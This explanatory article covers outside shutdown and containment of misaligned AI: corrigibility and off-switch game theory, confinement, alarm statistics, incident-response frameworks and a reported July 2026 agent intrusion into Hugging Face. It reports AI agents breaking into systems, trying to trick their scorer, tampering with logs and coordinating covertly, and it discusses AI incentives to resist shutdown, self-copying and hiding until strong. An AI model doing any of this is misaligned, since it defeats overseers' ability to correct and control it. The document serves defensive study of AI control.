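# Shutting Down or Containing a Misaligned AI from Outside, and Using AI to Do It

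## What it means to stop an AI from outside

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Stopping such a system from outside means ending its activity, or limiting what it can affect, through measures that work whether or not it cooperates, such as cutting its power, cancelling its passwords, blocking its network traffic or deleting its files. Engineers at the company that runs the system, security staff at another company whose machines it has entered, or a government may take these measures.

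People commonly say that stopping a misaligned AI needs little thought because we can just turn it off, and they are often right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the off switch "a practical and effective safeguard" in many settings. If a model runs on known machines, somebody can disconnect it, withdraw its permissions or shut down the hardware. According to their analysis, relying on the off switch assumes that someone recognises the dangerous activity in time, that people can reach the parts of the system where it is happening, and that interrupting it does no more harm than letting it continue. A customer-service chatbot on one company's servers easily meets these conditions. A system that routes ambulances may not meet the third, and one that has copied itself to strangers' computers does not meet the second.

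When the assumptions fail badly enough, the result is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The system responsible is usually called a "rogue AI". Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape control, but not at levels that would let them do so.

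### What there is to stop

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with the file that stores them and enough hardware can run the model. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run code or send messages. A copy is either one running instance of a model or one stored set of its weights. The operator is the company or person who runs the system and holds the accounts and machines it runs on, and may be different from the company that trained the model. Agents usually hold credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give a program access to a service.

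"Turning off the AI" could therefore mean several things. Ending one running copy leaves the others running and the weights on a disk. From here on, shutdown means ending a system's execution. Containment means limiting what the system can reach or affect, whether or not it is still running. Eradication means removing every copy of the system and every foothold, such as a stolen credential or a planted program, that could let it back in.

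Suppose a freight company runs an agent on a small model of its own. The agent has started to collect data it should not have, and it has left a copy of itself on a supplier's computer, with a timer that starts the copy at midnight. If the company ends the program on its own server and does nothing else, it has achieved shutdown, but the copy will start at midnight. If it leaves the program running but cuts the server's connections and blocks all traffic to and from the supplier's computer, it has achieved containment, because the agent keeps computing but can affect nothing beyond the two machines. Now suppose instead that the agent finished its task and exited last week, before anyone noticed. Nothing is running, so there is nothing to shut down or contain, but eradication is still necessary, which means that staff at both firms have to delete the stored copies, remove the timer and cancel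 the credentials.

### Building a system that accepts shutdown

One way to make shutdown dependable is to work on the system itself so that it does not resist, which is control from inside. Control from outside consists of whatever still works if the system does resist. A circuit breaker is outside control, but a stop message typed to an agent is inside control because the model has to act on it.

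*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the central idea of the inside approach. It defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Such a system also repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

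They also explain why this doesn't happen by default. They model an AI as an expected-utility maximiser, a system that gives every outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average score. For almost any way of scoring outcomes, such a system scores higher by running than by stopping, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button even if it has no survival instinct.

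An obvious repair is to award points for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points. If shutdown pays 10, the system gains by preventing a press of the button. If shutdown pays 500, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing something alarming. The reward has to match exactly what the system would otherwise expect to earn, and that amount changes with every action it takes. A technique called utility indifference makes the adjustment automatically. Write *N* for the utility of normal work, *S* for the utility of shutting down properly, and *a* for the system's first action. When someone presses the button, the system receives *S* plus a correction

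f(*a*) = E[*N* | button not pressed, *a*] − E[*S* | button pressed, *a*],

where E stands for the expected value. The correction makes the two cases equally good in expectation, and the system gains nothing by steering towards either.

Soares and colleagues show that this solves less than it seems to. The system now behaves exactly as though nobody will ever press the button, so it will not give up anything, however small, to make sure that the machinery it controls or the programs it writes also stop on command. More strangely, it has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever events turn out badly for it. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system on heads and 0 on tails, so that merely watching is worth 5 on average. If the system builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, then the coin shows heads in every case where the button stays unpressed. The calculation therefore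 returns 10, and the system builds the arm. They also think that penalties for deception do not fix the design, because a penalty gives the system a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception misses.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had the same aim but took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. They start from Alan Turing's remark in a 1951 radio lecture about keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and ask when a machine would have reason to allow this. In their game, a machine is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The machine's goal is to do whatever is good for the human, but it is not certain what that is.

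Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and dropping the action is worth 0. If the machine waits, a human who knows which case holds will permit the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does best by leaving the off switch under human control. By the general theorem behind this example, waiting beats acting by the expected harm that the veto averts (here 8) and beats dropping the action by the expected benefit that permission allows (here 6). The smaller of the two is the machine's incentive to keep its off switch. If the human judges well, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

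The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 8.5, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.5. If the human decides wrongly more than about one time in ten, waiting is worth less than acting, and the machine serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Now suppose the machine has a goal of its own, which scores the action +10 however it affects the human. Acting at once yields 10, while waiting yields 6 because the human will veto the action four times in ten. A working off switch therefore lowers the machine's expected score by 4 points.

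Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information in the game about what is good. A machine that could learn this some other way might have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. A machine that is unsure of everything is also of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the theory to any pattern of machine belief and human error, and calls the original's patterns typically unrealistic. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) raises what seems to be the most practical difficulty. If the programmers make a mistake in specifying what the human might value, the machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command, yet guarding against such mistakes is a large part of the off switch's purpose. Carey wants designs that obey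 under weaker assumptions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving the system shutdown itself as its goal, so that it switches off if it ever works out how to escape control. The standing objection is that such a system may manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

All of this work describes what a designer should build into a machine. But today's models acquire their behaviour in training, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control the result. Built-in controls may succeed for most systems, but in a misaligned system they have at least partly failed, and nobody can count on that system still accepting shutdown.

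Soares and colleagues would object to relying on outside measures. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a system smarter than its creators may find a way around limits they thought were secure. That seems right as advice on what to build, but it does not help an operator who finds that such a system is already running.

### Early work on confinement

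Researchers were studying how to contain an unwilling AI before today's AI agents made the question pressing. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow arrangement. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) specified engineering requirements for a container in which researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, before they knew its abilities and motives. The difficulty was that the tests needed to show whether the system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

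One illustration is a system trained to score highly at a Super Mario game. It exploits a bug in the game to write an enormous number into the score, then uses a flaw in the surrounding software to raise the score further, and eventually runs code on the server. Each escape earns it a higher score than the last, and it never intends harm.

Babcock and colleagues argue that containing an AI takes more than disconnecting it from the network. The container should also keep the system from tampering with the logs people read, include tripwires (automatic checks that halt the system when it misbehaves) and let staff restore the hardware to a clean state. Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden the developer. An easily reached off button is "light" containment. Restricting the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers is "heavy" and makes the system much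 less useful. In role-played experiments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked people playing his guards into releasing him, even though the guards had money at stake, and others repeated the result. Games between willing players are weak evidence about how real guards would behave, but they do give a reason to count guards among the parts of the container that can fail.

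Later work proved that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will do harm, though this does not rule out confining a particular system. The more immediate problem is commercial. A container of this kind blocks internet access first, and many customers want an agent because it can use the internet. Bengio and colleagues count access and permissions among the factors that determine how bad a loss of control could become, since a system with access to cloud computing could have opportunities to create new computing resources or take model weights out that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

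### Six conditions

Once a system is at work in the world, stopping it from outside takes six things.

1. Someone has to notice. Companies use monitors for this, programs (often AI models themselves) that watch another system and raise an alarm. Noticing has become harder in one respect: Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is a test, so good behaviour under test says less about behaviour in use.
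2. Someone has to locate the system, which means knowing the machines, accounts and copies involved.
3. Someone has to be able to reach it, with both the technical means and the authority. A kill switch, any prepared mechanism that lets an outsider halt a system quickly, reaches only the machines its builders connected it to.
4. The response has to move faster than the system spreads. A team that removes ten copies a day makes no headway if twelve new ones appear. Speed is a large part of the case for a countermeasure AI, an AI system that detects, contains, disables or removes another.
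5. Those responsible have to be able to bear the loss. Where a hospital or a payment network depends on the system, an operator may have every legal right to stop it and still not dare to.
6. Someone has to confirm that it has stopped. Silence is poor evidence, because a stored set of weights sends no traffic and uses no processor time.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar list, which includes the availability of independent fallbacks, but they say it yields no calibrated measure. The conditions can also conflict. Spare copies of a service make its loss easier to bear, but if the service itself is the problem, there are more copies to find. Some responses can begin before anyone understands the problem. An automatic limit can cut a system off at the first warning sign, though some of those warnings will be false alarms.

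### Three situations

How hard the conditions are to meet depends mostly on where the system is running. People who give the common reply are picturing the easiest case, in which the system runs on its operator's own machines. The operator has the list of accounts and the logs and controls the power supply, so finding and reaching the system should take minutes. Even then, nobody may notice a problem, or the business may be unable to do without the system.

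The second situation begins when the system acts on other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner of the invaded machines can disconnect them but may not know whose system is inside, while the system's operator may know a lot about it but have no right to touch the machines. How much the operator can stop depends largely on whether the model's weights have been copied elsewhere. If the model still runs only on the operator's hardware, shutting it down ends the activity, though any footholds it left on other machines must still be removed. If the weights have been copied to other machines, the operator's shutdown stops only the copy on its own hardware.

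In the third situation, many copies run in many countries, on hardware whose owners may not know about them or may want them there. No single switch or authority can stop them all, and one overlooked copy can start the spread again. In February 2026, there was limited evidence that an AI could bring this about unaided. Bengio and colleagues wrote then that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require, although in at least one laboratory study a model had copied what it took to be its own weights to new servers when it had the chance. That assessment predates the July intrusion, and some of the test results behind it come from models that were already old. The size of large models helps the defenders, because the weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a computer virus may need a few megabytes, and few household computers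 could run such a model. Copies can also spread without an AI escaping. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the stored copies are already in the third situation, and no one can recall them.

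## Recognising a loss of control and deciding to act

The first sign of a loss of control is usually a small irregularity in a computer log, which doesn't identify who or what caused it. For example, a password may be used from a new address, a machine may send data to an unfamiliar server at night, or a monitor may flag something an agent wrote.

Suppose that at three in the morning, the freight company's log shows the agent's credential being used again, this time from a new address, to send files out of a customer database. A thief may have stolen the credential, an engineer may have moved a scheduled backup to another server without telling anyone, or the agent may be collecting data that nobody asked for. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, because it records the credential and the files but not the reason. Staff can ask the engineer, look up who owns the address, and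 pause the agent to see whether the activity stops. These checks take time, and the pause can mislead them. If a second copy of the agent is running elsewhere, the activity will continue and staff may wrongly suspect a thief.

Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection software, which uses a language model to sift security records, raised the alarm because several signals fitted together. By 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, the company knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they ran on. It thought an attacker had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the agents came from an OpenAI test that had gone wrong.

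OpenAI received its own alerts before the break-in. Its technical report lists one on 27 June about a port sweep (a program trying one network entry point after another) and one on 5 July about an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. An alert on 19 July about unusual identity-related requests led to the investigation that found the link to the break-in, though at first the alert did not point to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

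The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows the idea of a checklist of warning signs from intelligence agencies. It proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The scale seems more useful for judging how the whole field is changing than for judging a single alarm. Most of the indicators describe what a system is trying to do, which a responder has to infer. Unauthorised acquisition of resources does appear in network logs, but a human thief could also be responsible for it.

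### How the suspected culprit changes the response

A company that misjudges the cause of a crisis loses time, but a government that does so may attack the country whose help it needs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the policy research organisation RAND designed to find out what officials would want to know and do in such a crisis.

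Each session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. The participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

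RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The mix varied a lot between runs. Junior analysts held nine of the twelve places in the third, and officials held all the places in the fourth.

All four groups debated who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on it. If China had launched it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further, which would be hard to do while also mobilising against China.

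Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, their term for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term is not entirely accurate, since isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised still harms its customers.

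Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed participants towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Yet all four groups questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of such systems, and they wanted to know which ones they could switch off selectively.

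Four role-played conversations are decent evidence of what officials and analysts would ask for, but much weaker evidence of how a government would behave. The exercise also skips the hardest step, identifying the culprit, because a briefer tells participants who it is in the second turn. In the real intrusion of July 2026, a week passed between the end of the break-in and the discovery of its source, even though both companies were American and willing to compare stolen credentials. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Such a company might well have had reasons not to answer Hugging Face's questions, and American officials would then have spent much longer in something like RAND's first turn, not knowing who was responsible.

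### Why most alarms are false

Responders also have to decide whether an alarm is real. Suppose a company's customers start one million agent runs a day, and ten of these are dangerous. The company's monitor catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about ten real ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

On an average day it catches 9.9 of the ten dangerous runs. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

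9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

When an alarm goes off, a responder needs to know how likely it is that the run is dangerous. This depends mostly on how rare dangerous runs are, and it differs from the 99% figure, which is the probability that a dangerous run sets off an alarm. Raising that figure to 100% would barely change how many alarms are real. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave about ten false alarms a day, so roughly half of all alarms would be real.

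A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same accuracy and checks only the runs that the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, only one false alarm a day remains, alongside 9.8 real ones. But both monitors may flag the same unusual but harmless activity, such as a customer legitimately testing networks for weaknesses. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 500 remain each day, and only about 2% of alarms are real.

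At ten minutes per alarm, having people review every alarm would take 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Because 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, reviewers would get used to dismissing them and be more likely to miss a real one.

The first response to an alarm therefore has to be mild enough for the company to repeat a thousand times a day over false alarms. Software can pause the one run and save its records, which interrupts about 0.1% of customers' work. A slower, more careful check can then release most of the paused runs. The company can wait for stronger evidence before cancelling credentials or cutting off a group of machines, and it should require stronger evidence still before shutting down the whole service. The 1% estimate applies only when the company knows nothing else about the alarm. Three alarms within an hour from a machine that holds administrator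 credentials justify a higher estimate, and a combination of signals is what alerted Hugging Face.

### Acting under doubt

A 1% chance of danger may still be reason enough to stop a system. It depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if nobody intervenes, *q* the share of that loss that stopping averts, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping pays on average when

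*p* × *L* × *q* > *C*.

Suppose the danger, if real, would cause a $500 million loss, stopping the system would avert 80% of it, and a shutdown costs $2 million. If the danger is certain, stopping saves $400 million. Stopping is therefore worth the cost when the probability of danger is above 0.5% (2 million divided by 400 million), so the operator should stop the system even if there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong.

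When applying this result, *p* has to be the probability of the loss *L*, not just the probability that the monitor is right. In the monitoring example, about 1% of alarms are real. Using that 1% as *p* would put it above the threshold, so the company would shut down its service at every alarm, at a cost of about $2 billion a day. Since each shutdown that prevents a disaster saves $400 million, this would be worthwhile only if about five such disasters were otherwise going to happen every day, and a company facing that many would already have been ruined. If one dangerous run in a hundred would grow into a disaster of that size, *p* after an alarm is about 0.01%, and stopping averts an average loss of $40,000. A $2 million shutdown is then far too expensive, but pausing the one run for $200 is clearly worthwhile.

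The formula also compares only stopping now and never stopping, but an operator can usually investigate first. Take *p* = 1% and the original figures. Stopping at once gains 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 − 2 = $2 million on average. Suppose instead that staff can learn the truth within an hour, but the system spreads in the meantime and *q* falls to 0.6. They will pay for a shutdown only if the danger is real, so waiting is better, with an average gain of 0.01 × (0.6 × 500 − 2) = $2.98 million. If *q* falls to 0.3, waiting gains only $1.48 million, so they should stop immediately. This is probably the best argument for containing a system before anyone understands it, since cutting its connections for an hour can keep *q* from falling while staff investigate.

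The rule sometimes gives a bad answer or no answer. If *L* is infinite, as some people would count human extinction, then any probability above zero justifies any finite cost, and even a false alarm becomes a reason to shut down everything. If the shutdown itself might also cause an unlimited loss, the rule cannot compare the two options. Very large finite losses cause a milder version of the problem. With *L* at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold for a $2 million shutdown falls to one in 40 million, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is a good reason to prepare, but it concerns the future of the technology and does not help much in deciding how to respond to a particular alarm.

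The rule fails differently against a system that hides until it is strong. Early on, the system gives almost no signs, so *p* might seem to be 0.1% while *q* is still 0.9, and stopping it appears to be worth $450,000. Later it acts openly and *p* rises to 50%, but by then it has spread so widely that stopping it averts only 0.2% of the loss, which is worth $500,000. Both figures are below $2 million, so an operator who applied the rule at these two moments would not stop the system at either. The operator therefore also needs precautions that don't depend on signs, such as fixed limits on what any agent can reach. A system could also fake signs. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its records, and a flood of decoys lowers the share of alarms worth acting on.

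Finally, whoever pays *C* may not bear all of *L*. If the operator would bear only a tenth of the $500 million, its own threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%. When the probability is between those figures, the operator saves money by leaving the system running at other people's expense.

### Matching the response to the kind of incident

The rule treats stopping as a single action with a known cost. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to match actions to incidents. His framework covers only catastrophic incidents, which he first divides into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. No response works in the impossible cases, so the remedy is to prepare in advance, for example by making sure that people can physically switch off power stations in a way software cannot override.

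He divides the remaining cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which arise from the way systems are built or connected. In an accidental case, trading agents might react to one another faster than anyone can intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI too heavily to agree to switch it off.

For accidental cases he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically when some measurement passes a limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices collapse, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. For adversarial cases he recommends escalation, a series of increasingly severe steps that people authorise one at a time. Each step stays in force until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an adversary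 can adapt and may be waiting for the restrictions to end.

Gruetzemacher combines this distinction with three classes of severity.

| Severity | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: measures affect at most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI |
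| Class 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

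The bottom left cell is hard to reconcile with the rest of Gruetzemacher's argument. He says a false alarm would do so much harm that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, except in extreme cases where people can no longer act themselves.

He proposes choosing a class of containment that would do roughly as much damage as the incident itself. This is the rule for acting under doubt with *p* (the chance that the danger is real) and *q* (the share of the loss that stopping would avert) both set to 1. The bar should be higher when there is doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and stopping would avert 80% of the loss, the threatened loss has to be at least 12.5 times the damage from containment to justify acting. He requires very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that such confidence may not be available quickly.

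Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident, verify it, or tell an accidental case from an adversarial one, and he lists these gaps among its limitations. But a responder has to know whether a case is accidental or adversarial before using the table.

The July intrusion is a fair test of whether that is possible in time, although it did far less damage than he has in mind. The extent of the intrusion was the easiest thing to establish. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Finding the source took a week, and understanding what the agents were trying to do took longest. By late July, Fortune (2026) had quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt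 (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour, and published their outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August.

Even then, the case did not fit either of Gruetzemacher's types, accidental or adversarial. The agents wanted to score well on a test, and nothing suggests that they set out to escape human control. About 1,200 of them coordinated through an unauthorised message board, which resembles his accidental cases. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that the agents also spent days trying to trick the program that scored them and tried to tamper with logs. A responder who watched them work around one barrier after another would have called that adversarial. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap, but he does not say which response should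 take priority when they do.

Responders can start work before they know a system's motive. They can see within hours whether it finds another route after someone blocks the first, and a system that does this needs the adversarial treatment whatever its motive. The first step is often the same for accidents and adversaries, since cutting off the affected machines suits both. The distinction matters more when someone has to decide whether to reconnect them. Mistaking an accident for an adversary prolongs the outage, while the opposite mistake lets the system back in. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, two days after taking a compromised service offline, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. A longer closure of that test environment would have delayed some research, but a payment network may have to reopen while the people responsible are still unsure whether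 they face an accident or an adversary.

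## Stopping a system on machines its operator controls

An operator that decides to act must also choose how much to stop. It can block a single action, cut the power to a whole building, or do something in between. Narrow measures cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, but they leave more of the system running.

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, compares each one with an order, and sends payment instructions to the bank. In an eight-hour day it pays 400 invoices averaging $5,000, or 50 payments totaling $250,000 an hour. The wholesaler runs the agent on its own servers, using a small model it trained itself. Training rewarded the model for leaving few invoices unpaid, and it has learned to pay invoices that match no order. At 10 a.m., two hours into the working day, a clerk notices one of these payments.

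### From one request to the stored weights

The narrowest step staff can take is to block one request, in this case a payment instruction. A program between the agent and the bank rejects it, and everything else continues. If the invoice was genuine, the supplier is paid late. Blocking one request is enough for a one-off mistake, but the wholesaler's agent will go on to the next bad invoice and may well retry the first.

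A session is one continuous piece of work, together with the instructions and notes that build up during it. The agent runs three sessions at once, each with its own batch of invoices. Ending one doesn't help much here, because the fault came from training and the other two sessions share it. It would help if something in that batch had misled the agent. Ending a session also leaves its batch half finished. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, whoever takes over the batch may pay the same invoice twice.

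Stopping the agent means ending all its sessions, so nobody is paying suppliers. At six minutes an invoice, processing the agent's daily invoices by hand takes 40 hours, or a full day for five people. After the sessions end, the agent's credentials still work, programs it started may still be running, and the bank is still processing the payments it sent.

Companies already sell tools for these first few layers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is presumably true only for services that check with MuleSoft's software, so a password the agent had copied for some other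 service would still work.

Cancelling credentials works even on copies that nobody has found. If a second copy of the payment agent is running on a forgotten test server, the bank will refuse that one too. But staff can only cancel the credentials they know about, and some services check a credential only at login, so a connection that is already open may keep working for a while. Cancelling a shared credential also cuts off everything else that uses it. If the payroll program logs in to the bank with the same key, wages stop too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, therefore advises companies to list all their agents and give each workload its own identity, which they can revoke separately.

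An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot thinks most companies should concentrate on this layer. His TechRadar opinion piece, *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, points out that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and agents, and that shutting them all down because of one would do more damage than the incident. His argument is convincing when staff know which agent is at fault and what it can reach, but he concedes that very few organisations know their own systems well enough.

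Blocking an agent's network access stops everything that travels over the connection, so the operator doesn't need a full list of the agent's credentials. The agent can still read and change files on its own machine. Other programs that share the connection also lose access, and staff may too, though they might need it to tell the bank to cancel payments.

Many companies also use a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times and restarts any that fail. Removing the agent from the scheduler's list prevents new copies from starting but doesn't affect those already running. Removing that one entry disrupts almost nothing else, whereas switching off the whole scheduler would also stop backups and other routine jobs.

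Cutting the power stops every program on a machine, including any that nobody knew about. It also erases the working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the agent was doing. When the power returns, the scheduler may start the agent again. The wholesaler can unplug the few servers in its cupboard, but Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug to pull. A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider can't cut the power itself and depends on the provider's controls.

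Finally, staff can delete the stored weights so that nobody can start the model from that file again. A copy that is already running will usually continue, because it has loaded the weights into memory. After deletion, the wholesaler would have to train a new model, and investigators could no longer study the old one. Moving the file to a disconnected disk is nearly as effective and can be reversed. An operator that rents access to another company's model has no weights to delete and can only end its own access.

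### The order of the steps

Suppose the wholesaler's staff first end the agent's process (the running program). The scheduler treats this as a crash and, ten seconds later, starts a new copy with the same credentials. The staff find out after twenty minutes, when new payments appear in the bank account. By then the new copy has sent about 17 payments, worth $85,000.

They should have dealt with the scheduler before the process. But if it takes ten minutes to find the right entry in the scheduler, another eight payments will go out while they look. It is therefore better to begin with whatever stops the harm fastest, even if it is crude, and then work towards the cause:

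1. Phone the bank and ask it to hold all outgoing payments.
2. Cut the agent's link to its model, so that it can't decide on any new steps.
3. Remove the agent from the scheduler.
4. Save the contents of the machine's memory, then end the agent's processes.
5. Cancel its credentials, and issue replacements only through a machine that the agent has never been able to use.
6. Move the weights offline and check everything the agent did.

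Cancelling the credentials sooner is risky, because an agent that loses its password while it can still consult its model and reach the network might look for another. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA warns that agents can stray from their tasks when they meet a blocked action. Staff should also wait to issue replacements, because an agent that is still on the machine could read them. However, if a copy that nobody can find is sending the money, staff should cancel the credential first, since none of the other steps that the wholesaler can take by itself would reach that copy.

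Following the right order won't bring back payments that have already gone. Gulf News uses a similar hypothetical agent to explain that stopping it may not cancel an instruction another system has received. The business has to find out whether each payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. By ten o'clock the wholesaler's agent has sent 100 instructions. If the bank has completed 60 and will release the other 40 at noon, staff have two hours to check those 40 and cancel the bad ones. They also have to find which of the 60 completed payments match no order and ask the recipients for the money back. Before they restart anything, they need to compare the bank's list with their own, or the replacement may pay some suppliers twice.

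### Cutting the link to the model

The second step in the list follows *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, published in August 2026. This is interim advice that the NCSC intends to replace with formal guidance. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC says an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and that this may take more than stopping the agent's own process. The NCSC also wants controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

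Cutting the link to the model keeps an agent from getting any further because the agent's program relies on the model for every decision. The program sends the model a text containing the task and everything that has happened so far, and the model returns the next step, such as looking up an order. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. In many companies the model runs on different machines, often in its developer's data centre, so staff can block the traffic without touching the machine the agent is on. If the scheduler restarts the agent, the new copy can't reach the model either.

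Programs that an agent has already written and started can keep running after its connection to the model is cut, because they no longer need the model. An agent with internet access might also be able to use another company's model. It is therefore safer to block all connections except those to approved addresses, which the NCSC recommends as the normal arrangement wherever possible. If all of a company's agents share one connection to the model, cutting it stops them all. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, which would let staff block one agent without stopping the others.

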